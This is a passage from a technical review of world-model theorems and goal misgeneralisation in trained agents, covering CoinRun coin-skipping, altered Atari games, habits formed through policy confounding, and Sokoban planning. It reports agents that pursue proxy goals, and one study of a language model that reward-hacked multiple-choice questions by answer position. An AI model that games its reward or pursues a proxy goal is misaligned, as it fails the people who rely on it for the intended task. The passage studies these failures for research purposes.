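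The proofs also assume a policy for each shift, as if the agent knew which intervention had occurred. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients, and so must already know how it affects their diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. Knowing what has changed makes the task easier, so an agent that isn't told about the change needs at least the same knowledge. That argument is sound, but it omits part of a real robot's task. In a new building, the robot must first notice that the lamp no longer tracks the bolt.

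The set of interventions is also very large. It includes fixing, shifting or flipping the value of any variable in the environment, including hidden ones, and every random mixture of such changes, so no one could test a robot on all of them. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to contain a less complete causal model. This seems likely, but their theorem does not establish how much of the model an agent must contain to pass a given set of tests.

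If coping with every shift requires a causal model, as the theorem implies, the training data must contain enough information to identify that model. Data from the training building fit both a model in which the bolt affects the lamp and one in which the lamp affects the bolt. The same ambiguity left sixteen policies with perfect scores in training. Without further assumptions or data from elsewhere, no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret under all interventions, however large the network.

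### Coping with new goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues let the agent's actions change the environment, as they do in most robot tasks, but keep the environment's rules fixed and vary only the goals. A goal in their theorem is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. It can also offer a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

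An agent has a failure rate of $\delta$ if, for every goal with at most $n$ sub-goals in sequence, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest probability that any policy could achieve. An agent with $\delta=0.1$ succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can reconstruct a world model from it. A world model here is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

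The method uses goals that force the agent to bet. Suppose pulling the sticky door opens it with unknown probability $P$. The experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can step left first, and then the door must open *at most* $k$ times in $N$ pulls. Or it can step right first, and then the door must open *more than* $k$ times in $N$ pulls. The robot cannot change how often the door opens, so the best it can do is to choose the likelier outcome. Its first step shows which outcome it has chosen. The experimenter then proceeds as follows:

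1. Start with $k=0$ and record the robot's first step.
2. Increase $k$ by one and ask again, until the robot changes from stepping right to stepping left. Call this value $k^*$.
3. Estimate the probability as $\hat P=k^*/N$.
4. Repeat this for every state, action and possible outcome.

If the door opens half the time and $N$ is 10, the probability of at most four openings is 0.38, so the best robot steps right when $k$ is 4. The probability of at most five openings is 0.62, so it steps left when $k$ is 5. The estimate is then 5/10, which is the door's true probability of opening. A robot with $\delta=0.1$ must make the same choices, because 0.38 is far less than 90 per cent of 0.62. With several hundred pulls, the two bets near the switching point become almost equally good, and an imperfect robot may switch slightly too early or too late.

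Each pull adds two sub-goals, one for returning to the door and pulling, and one for the outcome. With the first step, $N$ pulls require $n=2N+1$ sub-goals. The error of the estimate is at most

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ is the true probability of the outcome, $\hat P$ is the estimate, $n$ is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence and $\delta$ is the failure rate. For $P=0.5$, $\delta=0.1$ and $n=51$, the numerator is 0.5 and the denominator 45, which gives a maximum error of about 0.11. For $n=201$, the denominator is 180 and the maximum error about 0.05. Halving the error takes four times as many pulls.

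| Sub-goals $n$ | Pulls $N$ | Maximum error, $P=0.5$, $\delta=0.1$ | Maximum error, $P=0.5$, $\delta=0.9$ | Maximum error, $P=0.01$, $\delta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 25 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.021 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.010 |
| 2,001 | 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must contain a fairly accurate model if it does so on long enough goals. But that model can still miss rare events. If a lock jams on one pull in a hundred, an error of 0.01 is as large as the probability of a jam, so an agent that handles 201 sub-goals well need not contain any information that the lock can jam. Rare exceptions are often what an agent must know about to hold back at the right time.

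The proof requires good performance only on the betting goals, not on every goal of the same length. It also assumes a finite environment with fixed rules that the agent fully observes. The agent must be able to reach every state from every other, so the proof doesn't cover a robot that could permanently break off the door handle.

### A test with agents that sometimes fail completely

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. Every agent failed some goals completely, so the worst-case failure rate was 1 and the bound guaranteed nothing. The reconstruction still worked for agents with 10,000 steps of experience, with an average error of 0.066 when the goals' depth setting was 10 and 0.034 when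 it was 50. For agents with only 500 steps, the error stayed above 0.15 even at the largest setting, 600.

Good average performance can therefore be enough in practice. But each agent learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. The experiment shows that the method can use the agent's choices alone to recover a model known to be there, but not that a network trained end to end on reward has one.

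### When no world model is necessary

Agents are an exception if each of their goals must come true right after their first action. Richens and colleagues call such agents *myopic* and prove that the policy of an optimal myopic agent need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

This is because such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. Suppose pulling and pushing are equally likely to open a door. Either choice is optimal whether both work 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the time, so the agent's choice doesn't show how likely they are to work. The probability can be inferred from the agent's choices on the longer goals, because those require it to compare different numbers of successes of the same action.

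A policy can thus take the right action for every immediate goal in a fixed environment and still contain no world model in this sense. Much of what a robot does at a door is of this kind. The agents in Richens and Everitt's theorem also make only one decision, but their environment can change, and they need a causal model to decide well under every intervention.

### Why new environments demand more than new goals

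Richens and colleagues combine the two theorems to conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with new environments than with new goals. To plan for any goal in a fixed environment, an agent needs only the probabilities of the next states. These include the effects of its own actions, but they generally do not determine which of two variables that change at the same time causes the other.

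In the training building, the lamp and the bolt always match, whatever the robot does. A robot with a perfect world model of that building could predict both at every step, and carry out any sequence of goals there, without knowing which controls the other. But when the electrician rewires the lamp, the robot needs to know whether the bolt will change too.

This limits what the 2025 theorem can establish about proxy cues. A robot could fully meet the theorem's conditions in the training building and still pull at a locked door under a lit lamp in the next one. The combination "locked and lit" never occurs in the first building, so the world model that the theorem guarantees doesn't cover it. Success on a wide variety of goals is good evidence that a policy contains information about what its actions do in that environment, but much weaker evidence that its behaviour will carry over when the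 environment changes.

Both theorems are also more relevant to whether an action is feasible than to whether it is called for. Richens and Everitt hold the utility fixed, and in the 2025 theorem the agent receives its goal in a precise formal language. Assuming that the agent performs well already means assuming that it acts on that goal correctly. Neither proof addresses how a robot could work out from a vague remark whether someone wants the door open.

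### Randomness and hidden states

The 2025 proof assumes the agent never acts at random and can see the whole state. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

An agent that chooses at random reveals less, because a single choice may be an accident. Cifuentes therefore looks at which first step the agent is more likely to take, and requires a failure rate below one half. The limit is needed because an agent could reach one half by tossing a coin to pick between the two bets. One bet always wins, so this agent succeeds half the time, which is at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices contain no information about the door. Below the limit, an agent that randomises still needs a world model, though the guarantee is looser. With 100 pulls, $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, Cifuentes's maximum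 error is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that never randomises.

He also shows that much simpler bets are enough. The experimenter can ask the robot to choose between a run of openings and a run of failures. If an optimal robot prefers to bet on seven openings in a row over one failure, but on one failure over eight openings, the probability that the door opens must lie between about 0.80 and 0.81. Each of these bets combines only two possible sequences, whereas the original bets combine a very large number. The error also shrinks faster as the goals get longer, roughly in proportion to $\log n/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. An agent can therefore be considerably less general than Richens and colleagues assumed and still have to contain a world model.

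The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In the proof, an optimal agent can wander at random until it reaches the right place, because there is no penalty for taking a long time. Its only real decision is the first one, for which it must have the right probability. It may achieve its goal without any sign that it has done so.

This is possible because the goals refer to the true states of the environment. A goal about the bolt inside the door frame would refer to the bolt's actual position, whether or not the robot could ever check it. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. An agent that sees the same thing in every state can meet all such goals without any information about the true states. His theorem therefore gives little assurance about a robot whose training rewarded it only for what its camera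 recorded. He suspects that adding a penalty for delay might also make the result false.

### Agents that are good only in places

Staying within a single failure rate for all goals is a strong requirement. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that a suboptimal policy cannot meet it if the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state and the goal. For any failure rate below 1, there is a goal long enough that such a policy exceeds that rate.

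If an agent completes each sub-goal 99 per cent as often as the best agent, it completes a goal with 300 sub-goals only about 5 per cent as often. A larger $n$ tightens the error bound, but the rising $\delta$ loosens it. For an outcome with probability 0.5, this agent's bound is tightest at about 100 sub-goals, where the maximum error is roughly 0.12, and it loosens beyond that. Longer goals therefore do not guarantee an arbitrarily accurate model when an agent's small errors multiply.

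Lu and colleagues respond by checking one transition at a time, where a transition is a particular action in a particular state leading to a particular next state. If the agent's failure rate $\delta$ is below one half on goals that depend only on that transition, the error of the estimate is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

where $n$ is now the number of times the bet repeats the transition. The first term shrinks quickly as $n$ grows, but the second does not shrink at all. For $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, it stays at about 0.03 however long the goals are. The new bound is thus most useful for agents that are nearly perfect on goals of moderate length. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, it guaranteed an error below 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the earlier bound.

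They then tried this in a maze with 625 states. The agent had learned a model of the maze from a limited amount of random movement and used it to plan its routes. When the experimenters placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, the agent consistently fetched the key and unlocked the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. An agent can evidently have a good model of what its actions do in one part of an environment and a poor one in another.

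The check requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions pass. It is therefore suited to auditing an agent in a simulator or another environment that the auditors already understand, but it cannot certify an agent in a building for which nobody has reliable data.

Lu and colleagues also prove that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would be competent. For example, a robot that keeps pulling at locked doors would be behaving sensibly in a building where locked doors often give way. The robot might contain a false model like this, or it might contain the right model and plan badly. We can't tell which from its behaviour alone, so Lu and colleagues make no claim about what an agent has learned where it does poorly.

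### Containing the information and using it

These theorems apply only to agents that meet a demanding condition, and none of them shows that ordinary training produces an agent that generalises well. A policy that follows the lamp does not meet Richens and Everitt's condition, so their theorem implies nothing about what that policy contains. Researchers have to test whether a given policy meets such a condition, and game-playing agents have failed when researchers altered a familiar game.

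Even a policy that meets the condition need not use its world model to decide what to do. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes the information, not that the agent plans with it. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal and every history would satisfy their theorem, and an experimenter could reconstruct the transition probabilities from the points where its entries switch from right to left. But an agent could look up an entry without predicting what the door will do. To tell whether a trained network predicts or only stores the answers, researchers have to examine its internal workings, where some have found signs of planning.

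## Game-playing agents tested on altered games

Games make it easy to find out what a policy's actions depend on. A researcher can move one object, leave everything else unchanged and run the policy through thousands of levels, which would be impractical in physical environments.

### A coin that was always in the same place

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The only way to score is to reach the coin, which is worth 10 points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The obstacles and monsters changed from level to level, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere the player could reach.

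The agents still jumped and dodged competently in the test levels, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues first called this an "objective robustness failure" and later adopted the name *goal misgeneralisation* from Shah, Varma and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022).

An agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident, so counting these failures takes some care. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training, which took 200 million steps, and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline that ignored the screen and picked at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. Armstrong and colleagues think even that small lead could come from avoiding monsters and lava. Some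 of the trained agent's misses were probably deaths on the way, which are failures of skill and don't show whether the agent was looking for the coin.

A cleaner comparison tests the same agent with the coin visible and with it hidden. Shah and colleagues did this in their own version of the experiment and found that the agent scored almost the same either way, so it can hardly have been steering towards the coin. Langosco and colleagues' agents did miss the coin a little less often than an agent that could not see it, so they may have kept a weak tendency to move towards it.

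A better score was possible on the test levels. In a proprietary method from Armstrong and colleagues, the agent explores 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward, forms two hypotheses about what the original reward was for, and presents a picture for each. A person picks the picture that shows the right outcome, and the agent then trains on the matching hypothesis. That choice is the only new information about the reward that the agent gets. The agent reached 71.70 per cent, but this is an easier problem than the original test because the agent gets to practise in the new levels, and the figures come from the method's developers.

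If the agent wasn't running to the coin, it might have been running to the wall beside it or just to the right. Langosco and colleagues tested these two explanations by making it possible to pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

Alongside the actor, which chooses the actions, PPO also trains a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, its estimate peaked just before the agent passed through. The critic had learned to associate reward with a place, while the actor had learned to move in a particular direction, even though they shared most of one network and had trained on the same reward. Someone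 predicting the agent's behaviour from the critic's estimates would have wrongly expected it to stop at the wall.

### Losing a skill and misusing one

An agent may fail in a changed game because it can no longer play, or because it plays well but pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent. In a simulated 3D landscape, the agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at first. During training, another player that knows the order visits them in that order, and the agent learns to follow it.

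When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they instead replaced the expert with a player that always visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that player around every obstacle and kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, so the agent scored worse by following skilfully than it would have by getting stuck. In both games the agent had learned how to follow, but following helps only if the other player knows the way.

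Langosco and colleagues give a formal way to tell these failures apart. Suppose someone records the agent's route $\tau$ through the new environment. They compute how probable that route is if it came from an agent pursuing some reward $R$, and how probable it is if it came from a "device", a fixed rule that reacts to whatever is in front of it:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

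The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each reward or device was beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is, on average, larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. The agent then appears to be pursuing a goal other than the intended one.

They checked this on a 20-by-20 grid. A route straight to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, while a mostly random one had a probability of about 0.07. But they scripted these routes to imitate each kind of failure, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun, the judgement that the agent is "going right" is based on its behaviour in tests such as the permeable wall.

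Shah and colleagues' definition is stricter because it also requires that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally take this to mean that the agent could do the task after a little further tuning. An agent that missed the coin because it could not make the jump would not count. Neither definition requires the network to contain anything like a desire for a goal. Shah and colleagues say only that the agent's behaviour can be viewed as carrying out some task well, such as "run to the right".

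### Training levels with counterexamples

The 100,000 training levels differed from one another, but the coin was always in the same place relative to the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents ran past it far less often in the test, and adding more random levels reduced this further. Shah and colleagues moved the coin only within the last fifth of each training level, and their agent then found coins anywhere in the level.

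The link between the goal and its location was harder to break in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it still went there when they moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step. The agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the proxy was sometimes wrong during training.

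Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld shows the same thing for an action that is useful only some of the time. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one each time a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact but earn no points. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters are around and apples once they are gone. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In a 200-step test, it destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed instead of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes switched to apples almost exactly as one trained on 200-step episodes did.

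The short episodes contained the information needed to get this right, since the agent sometimes ate an apple and got a point but never got a point for a shield. However, a policy that nearly always prefers shields does well in 25 steps, so training put little pressure on the agent to learn when to stop.

Langosco and colleagues found similar behavior in a game with keys and chests. The agent scored only by opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys drawn in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had.

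Sometimes the training data do not make clear what the designer intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. Nothing in training had favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from the learning algorithm and the network. Choosing the gem was an error if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, but the reward had not specified that.

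The same pattern appears outside games. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a language model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A learned to choose by position. The remedy in all these cases is to include levels in which the proxy fails. Someone has to think of the proxy first, unless the training process can find such levels itself, which methods that choose levels by minimax regret try to do.

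### Atari games made easier

Many researchers have tested agents on harder versions of their training games, but an agent may fail these only because they are harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore mostly made games easier. They could not edit the Atari games' proprietary code, so they overwrote values in each game's memory while it ran. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 variants of over 33 games. In one variant of *Freeway*, the cars don't move. In a variant of another game, no monkeys punch the kangaroo or throw coconuts as she climbs to her joey.

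*Pong* shows how altering a game can expose an agent's reliance on a proxy. Each player moves a paddle to hit a ball past the other. The game moves the enemy's paddle up or down toward the ball, so the enemy's height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent can learn to position its own paddle by watching the enemy.

To break that link, Blüml and colleagues found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. A positive value means the ball is moving towards the agent. While the value is positive, their program keeps resetting the enemy to its previous vertical position, so the enemy stands still until the agent has returned the ball. The ball and the agent's paddle work as before. If anything the game is easier, so a player who watches the ball has no reason to do worse.

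Earlier work by Delfosse and colleagues found that *Pong* agents perform worse if the enemy is hidden or behaves differently. Maps of the image regions that influence an agent's choices had not revealed this weakness. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent that follows the ball.

The tests covered 17 games and about 30 variants. Each agent had trained on a single game for 200 million frames, roughly 39 days of play at normal speed. Most used standard methods that learn from pixels, including DQN, C51, i-DQN, PPO and IMPALA. Others were *object-centric*, meaning they first extract the objects on the screen and then choose actions based on those objects. Blüml and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 matched random play and 1 matched an expert human, then averaged the middle half of the results.

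Every type of agent scored significantly lower on the variants. IMPALA, the pixel-based agent with the most complex network, still averaged above the expert human level but lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 variants that Blüml and colleagues examined most closely. The other pixel-based agents lost more. SCoBots, object-centric agents whose policies are decision trees, lost the least, with drops below 30 per cent on 9 of the 15.

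To check that the variants were easier, the researchers recruited roughly 130 people online to play one game each. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played the variant for 15 minutes. People scored higher on the variant than on the original in 13 of the 15 games, in most cases by a lot. Their scores fell slightly in *Bank Heist*, where the variant adds police cars that constantly chase the player but also raises the reward for each robbery, and noticeably in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the variant has a different maze. Even there, people's scores fell much less than the agents' did.

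The contrast is large, but the design of the comparison exaggerates it somewhat. The human players all played the variant last, so part of their improvement may come from practice. They also had only half an hour to specialize in one version of a game, much less time than the agents had. And Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 variants because most agents did worse on them and people were expected to cope, so "10 out of 15" doesn't estimate how often simplifying a game harms an agent's performance.

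### An easier game is still an unfamiliar one

The *Pong* result may mean that the agents had been using the enemy's paddle to find the ball, but it could also be a reaction to unfamiliar pictures. A still enemy produces pictures that ordinary *Pong* hardly ever does, such as the enemy at the top of the screen with the ball at the bottom. A network may respond erratically to any picture far from its training data, whether or not it had used the enemy to find the ball. The human study doesn't rule this out, because people have a lifetime's experience of things that stop moving or change colour, while these agents had seen only one game.

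Colour changes had very little effect on the object-centric agents, but most gameplay changes still made them perform much worse. Unfamiliar pixels therefore can't be the whole explanation for the drop, although unfamiliar arrangements of objects still could be.

To identify the cue an agent relies on, an experiment has to predict the mistake the agent will make when that cue is altered. If a *Pong* agent uses the enemy paddle as a stand-in for the ball, freezing the enemy near the top should make the agent move its own paddle too high, and freezing it near the bottom should make the agent move too low. If the change merely confuses the agent, its misses should have no consistent direction. The score falls in both cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own. It would also help to disturb an object unrelated to the ball's position just as much and check that the agent still plays well.

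By this standard, the CoinRun experiments are better evidence about which cue a policy follows. An agent that follows direction should run through a permeable wall, while one that follows the wall should stop. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times and could still jump and dodge. HackAtari is better evidence about how widely policies break when a game changes, because it covers many more games and training methods.

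Researchers can also make the test narrower or the policy easier to read. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes one component of a small grid world at a time, such as the starting position or whether the obstacles move. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which show the conditions for each action. In a grid world with lava and a goal that stayed in one place, reading the tree revealed the goal misgeneralisation. It is much harder to find by reading the networks that most game-playing agents use.

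### Habits that an agent creates for itself

In CoinRun, the designers created a misleading correlation by putting the coin next to the wall. An agent can also create one through its own behaviour. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this *policy confounding* and illustrates it with a small maze, the Frozen T-Maze.

At the start, the agent sees a green or a purple signal, which tells it which of two goals at the far end is the right one. It gains 1 for reaching that goal and loses 1 for reaching the other, and each step costs 0.1. The signal is visible only at the start, but the agent can remember what it has seen. Its habit then develops as follows:

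1. Early in training, the agent wanders, so it may be anywhere in the maze after either signal. To know which goal is right, it has to remember the signal.
2. As it improves, it settles on two routes. After a green signal it takes the upper one, and after a purple signal the lower one.
3. From then on, whenever the agent is on the upper route, the signal was green. Its position now tells it everything that the signal would.
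4. Remembering the signal no longer improves its score, so the network can stop using it and choose its moves from position alone.

This works as long as nothing pushes the agent off its route. In the test, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip between the upper and lower routes. An agent that remembers a green signal can still walk to the green goal from there, but one that relies on its position goes to the purple goal and loses a point.

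Averaged over ten PPO training runs, scores in the icy and ordinary mazes rose together at first. With more training, as the agents settled on their routes, their scores in the icy maze fell. Their scores in the ordinary maze, where they trained, stayed high, so the training score did not reflect the decline.

The formal definition uses the do-operator, the same notation for interventions as in causal models. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state that the policy's network keeps, here the agent's position. The policy $\pi$ confounds this representation if, for some states and actions, forcing $\Phi$ to take a value $\phi$ gives a different result from finding it with that value. The difference may be in the reward for an action $a$:

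$$R^\pi(\phi,a)\neq R^\pi(\text{do}(\phi),a)$$

It may also be in the probability that $\Phi$ has some value $\phi'$ after the action:

$$P^\pi(\phi'\mid\phi,a)\neq P^\pi(\phi'\mid\text{do}(\phi),a)$$

When the agent reaches the green goal by its usual route, the reward is always $+1$, because the signal must have been green. But if someone places the agent there, the signal could have been either color, so the reward may be $+1$ or $-1$.

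In general, the agent needs both signal and position to predict rewards, but position is enough on its two usual routes. Suau and colleagues prove that a policy's representation is confounded whenever the states the policy visits require fewer variables than the whole task does.

The same could happen to the robot at the door. Suppose it has learned to go to the door only when someone asks. After enough training, being at the door always means that someone has asked, so the robot no longer needs to keep track of the request. If a cleaner later pushes it up to the door, it will pull the handle even though no one has asked. Only the way the robot reached the door has changed, while the building, the lock and the meaning of a request are the same as before.

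Suau and colleagues built a second maze, Key2Door, around a condition of this kind. The agent has to pick up a key near one end of a corridor before it can open a door at the other end. In training, it always starts near the key, so it always has the key when it reaches the door. In the test, it starts near the door without the key, and agents trained with PPO did badly. A policy that has learned "open the door when you reach it" doesn't depend on whether the agent has the key.

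The problem can also arise without forgetting. In a third environment, Diversion, the agent can always see which row it is in. Its best route never enters the bottom row, so it can ignore which row it is in. It then does badly when a diversion sign forces it into the bottom row.

### Keeping old experience in the training data

DQN continued to do well in the ordinary and altered versions of all three environments long after it had found the best route. PPO learns only from its current policy's experience, whereas DQN also learns from stored older experience, including its early exploration. In that older data, the agent's position doesn't always predict the signal, so the network can't ignore the signal without risking errors.

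DQN also did worse on the ice when Suau and colleagues cut its store of past experiences from 100,000 to 10,000, because the store filled with recent, very similar routes. It recovered when they made it take a random action 10 per cent of the time. PPO kept its performance on the ice when random actions replaced a fifth of its own, but the same kind of noise was not enough in Key2Door.

This remedy works because the agent can break the correlation by behaving differently. When the environment produces the correlation, training has to include different environments. The remedy would not have helped in CoinRun, where the coin was at the end of every level whatever the agent did. It can't help much in *Pong* either, because the enemy follows the ball however the agent plays. DQN agents did badly on the HackAtari variants too, even though they store old experience.

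### The advantage function

PPO's failures in these mazes may partly come from a common detail of how programmers implement it. Methods such as PPO increase or decrease the probability of each action they have tried, by an amount that depends on how well it turned out. The simplest measure is the action's long-run value $Q(s,a)$. Many methods use the *advantage* instead, which is how much better the action is than what the policy achieves on average from that state:

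$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Programmers normally subtract $V$ because it makes learning less noisy. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, argues that it also weakens confounded habits. If the agent's representation keeps only its position, then $V$ is an average over every situation the agent has met at that position, with and without the key. Suau proves that the advantage then equals

$$A_\Phi(s,a)=\big(1-P(s,a\mid\Phi(s))\big)\big(Q(s,a)-\tilde Q\big)$$

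where $P(s,a\mid\Phi(s))$ is the probability of this particular situation and action, given the position, and $\tilde Q$ is the average value of all the other combinations of situation and action at that position. The first factor is small for whatever the agent does all the time and close to 1 for whatever it rarely does.

Suau calculates the effect at the cell next to the door in Key2Door, where moving right opens the door if the agent has the key. The table compares policies that differ in their probability of taking the best action.

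| Probability of best action | Share of visits with key | Value of moving right, with key | Advantage, with key | Value of moving right, without key | Advantage, without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 1 | 0.040 | 0 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

The first row is consistent with the formula. An agent that moves at random has the key and moves right in $0.832\times0.5=0.416$ of its choices at this cell, so the first factor is 0.584. The other combinations average about 0.477, and multiplying 0.584 by $1-0.477$ gives 0.305.

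With raw values, every successful move to the right counts for 1, however routine, and a move to the right without the key counts for 0, so the updates never directly push the agent away from that move. Since the agent almost always has the key here, the updates in effect train it to move right at this cell whether or not it has the key. With the advantage, a routine success soon counts for almost nothing, while the rare attempt without the key counts strongly against moving right. The updates therefore favor continuing to check for the key.

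Subtracting $V$ doesn't change the average update over unlimited data. It matters in practice because an agent learns from small batches, and a batch may easily contain no visits where the agent lacks the key.

Suau tested this with PPO and an older method, REINFORCE, in the same three environments. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the ordinary and the altered versions, while agents trained on raw values did poorly in the altered ones. PPO had failed in the earlier test even though it normally uses advantages. Suau attributes this to most PPO programs rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which undoes the effect. Consistent with this, PPO did badly in the altered Key2Door with rescaling and well without it. Larger batches also helped the agents trained on raw values in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

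In the Frozen T-Maze, Suau also tested directly which cue the agents used. He took an agent's remembered observations, switched the signal from green to purple or purple to green, and measured how much the probabilities of its next actions changed. After 100,000 steps, the agent trained on raw values responded to the switch only at the start of the maze. The agent trained on advantages responded throughout, and it still used a variety of routes. This test gives stronger evidence of which cue an agent uses than a lower score on the ice does, because only the signal changed.

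Suau's environments are tiny and designed to bring out the problem, and he draws no conclusions about more complex ones. The proof assumes that the program measures $Q$ at least partly from complete runs. If a network estimates $Q$ instead, that network may also ignore the key, and the theorem no longer holds as stated. The advantage also only changes how much weight the agent's experiences carry. A rare attempt without the key can teach the agent something, but the original CoinRun agents never had a training level with the coin elsewhere, so they had no such experience to weight more heavily.

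### How common the problem is

Researchers designed most of these experiments to produce a failure, so the results show that ordinary training can lead to one but not how often it does. Shah and colleagues make this point about their own examples and suggest measuring how many of the features that stay fixed in training cause goal misgeneralisation when they vary in a test. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the broader question of whether an agent's behaviour in a new environment can be predicted from its training. It tests agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 changed environments. Unlike a single game with a moved coin, a set of that size can show which training histories tend to produce which behaviour.

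## What is found inside the networks of trained agents

Altering a game can show which cue an agent's behaviour follows, but not how its network turns that cue into an action. Some researchers have therefore looked for plans inside the networks. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban in this way in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

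### When a push is right

In Sokoban, the agent moves around a walled 8-by-8 grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free. The agent can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The usual scoring subtracts 0.1 for each step, adds 1 for putting a box on a target, and adds 10 for solving the level.

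Bush and colleagues built levels in which a single push would put a box on a target at the entrance to a corridor. Another box and target lie at the far end of the corridor. A box at the entrance would permanently block the agent's way in, so the agent should push the first box aside and go in.

The agent can push the box onto the target either way, but whether it should depends on squares far down the corridor. A policy that has learned "push a box onto the target next to it" would be right in many levels but wrong in this one. A plan that includes the trip down the corridor rules out making the push before that trip, because the box would block the agent's way through the mouth.

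Bush and colleagues' agent solved none of 200 such levels when it could move immediately, but it solved the vast majority when they held it still for the first few steps while its network kept running. A fixed reaction to the whole layout could also solve such a level if training had covered a similar enough one, but it would produce the same action however long the network ran, so it would not explain this improvement.

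### A network that can use extra time

The network is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a design Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is *model-free*, meaning that it has no built-in component for predicting the next state and no built-in planning procedure. Bush and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning for 250 million steps.

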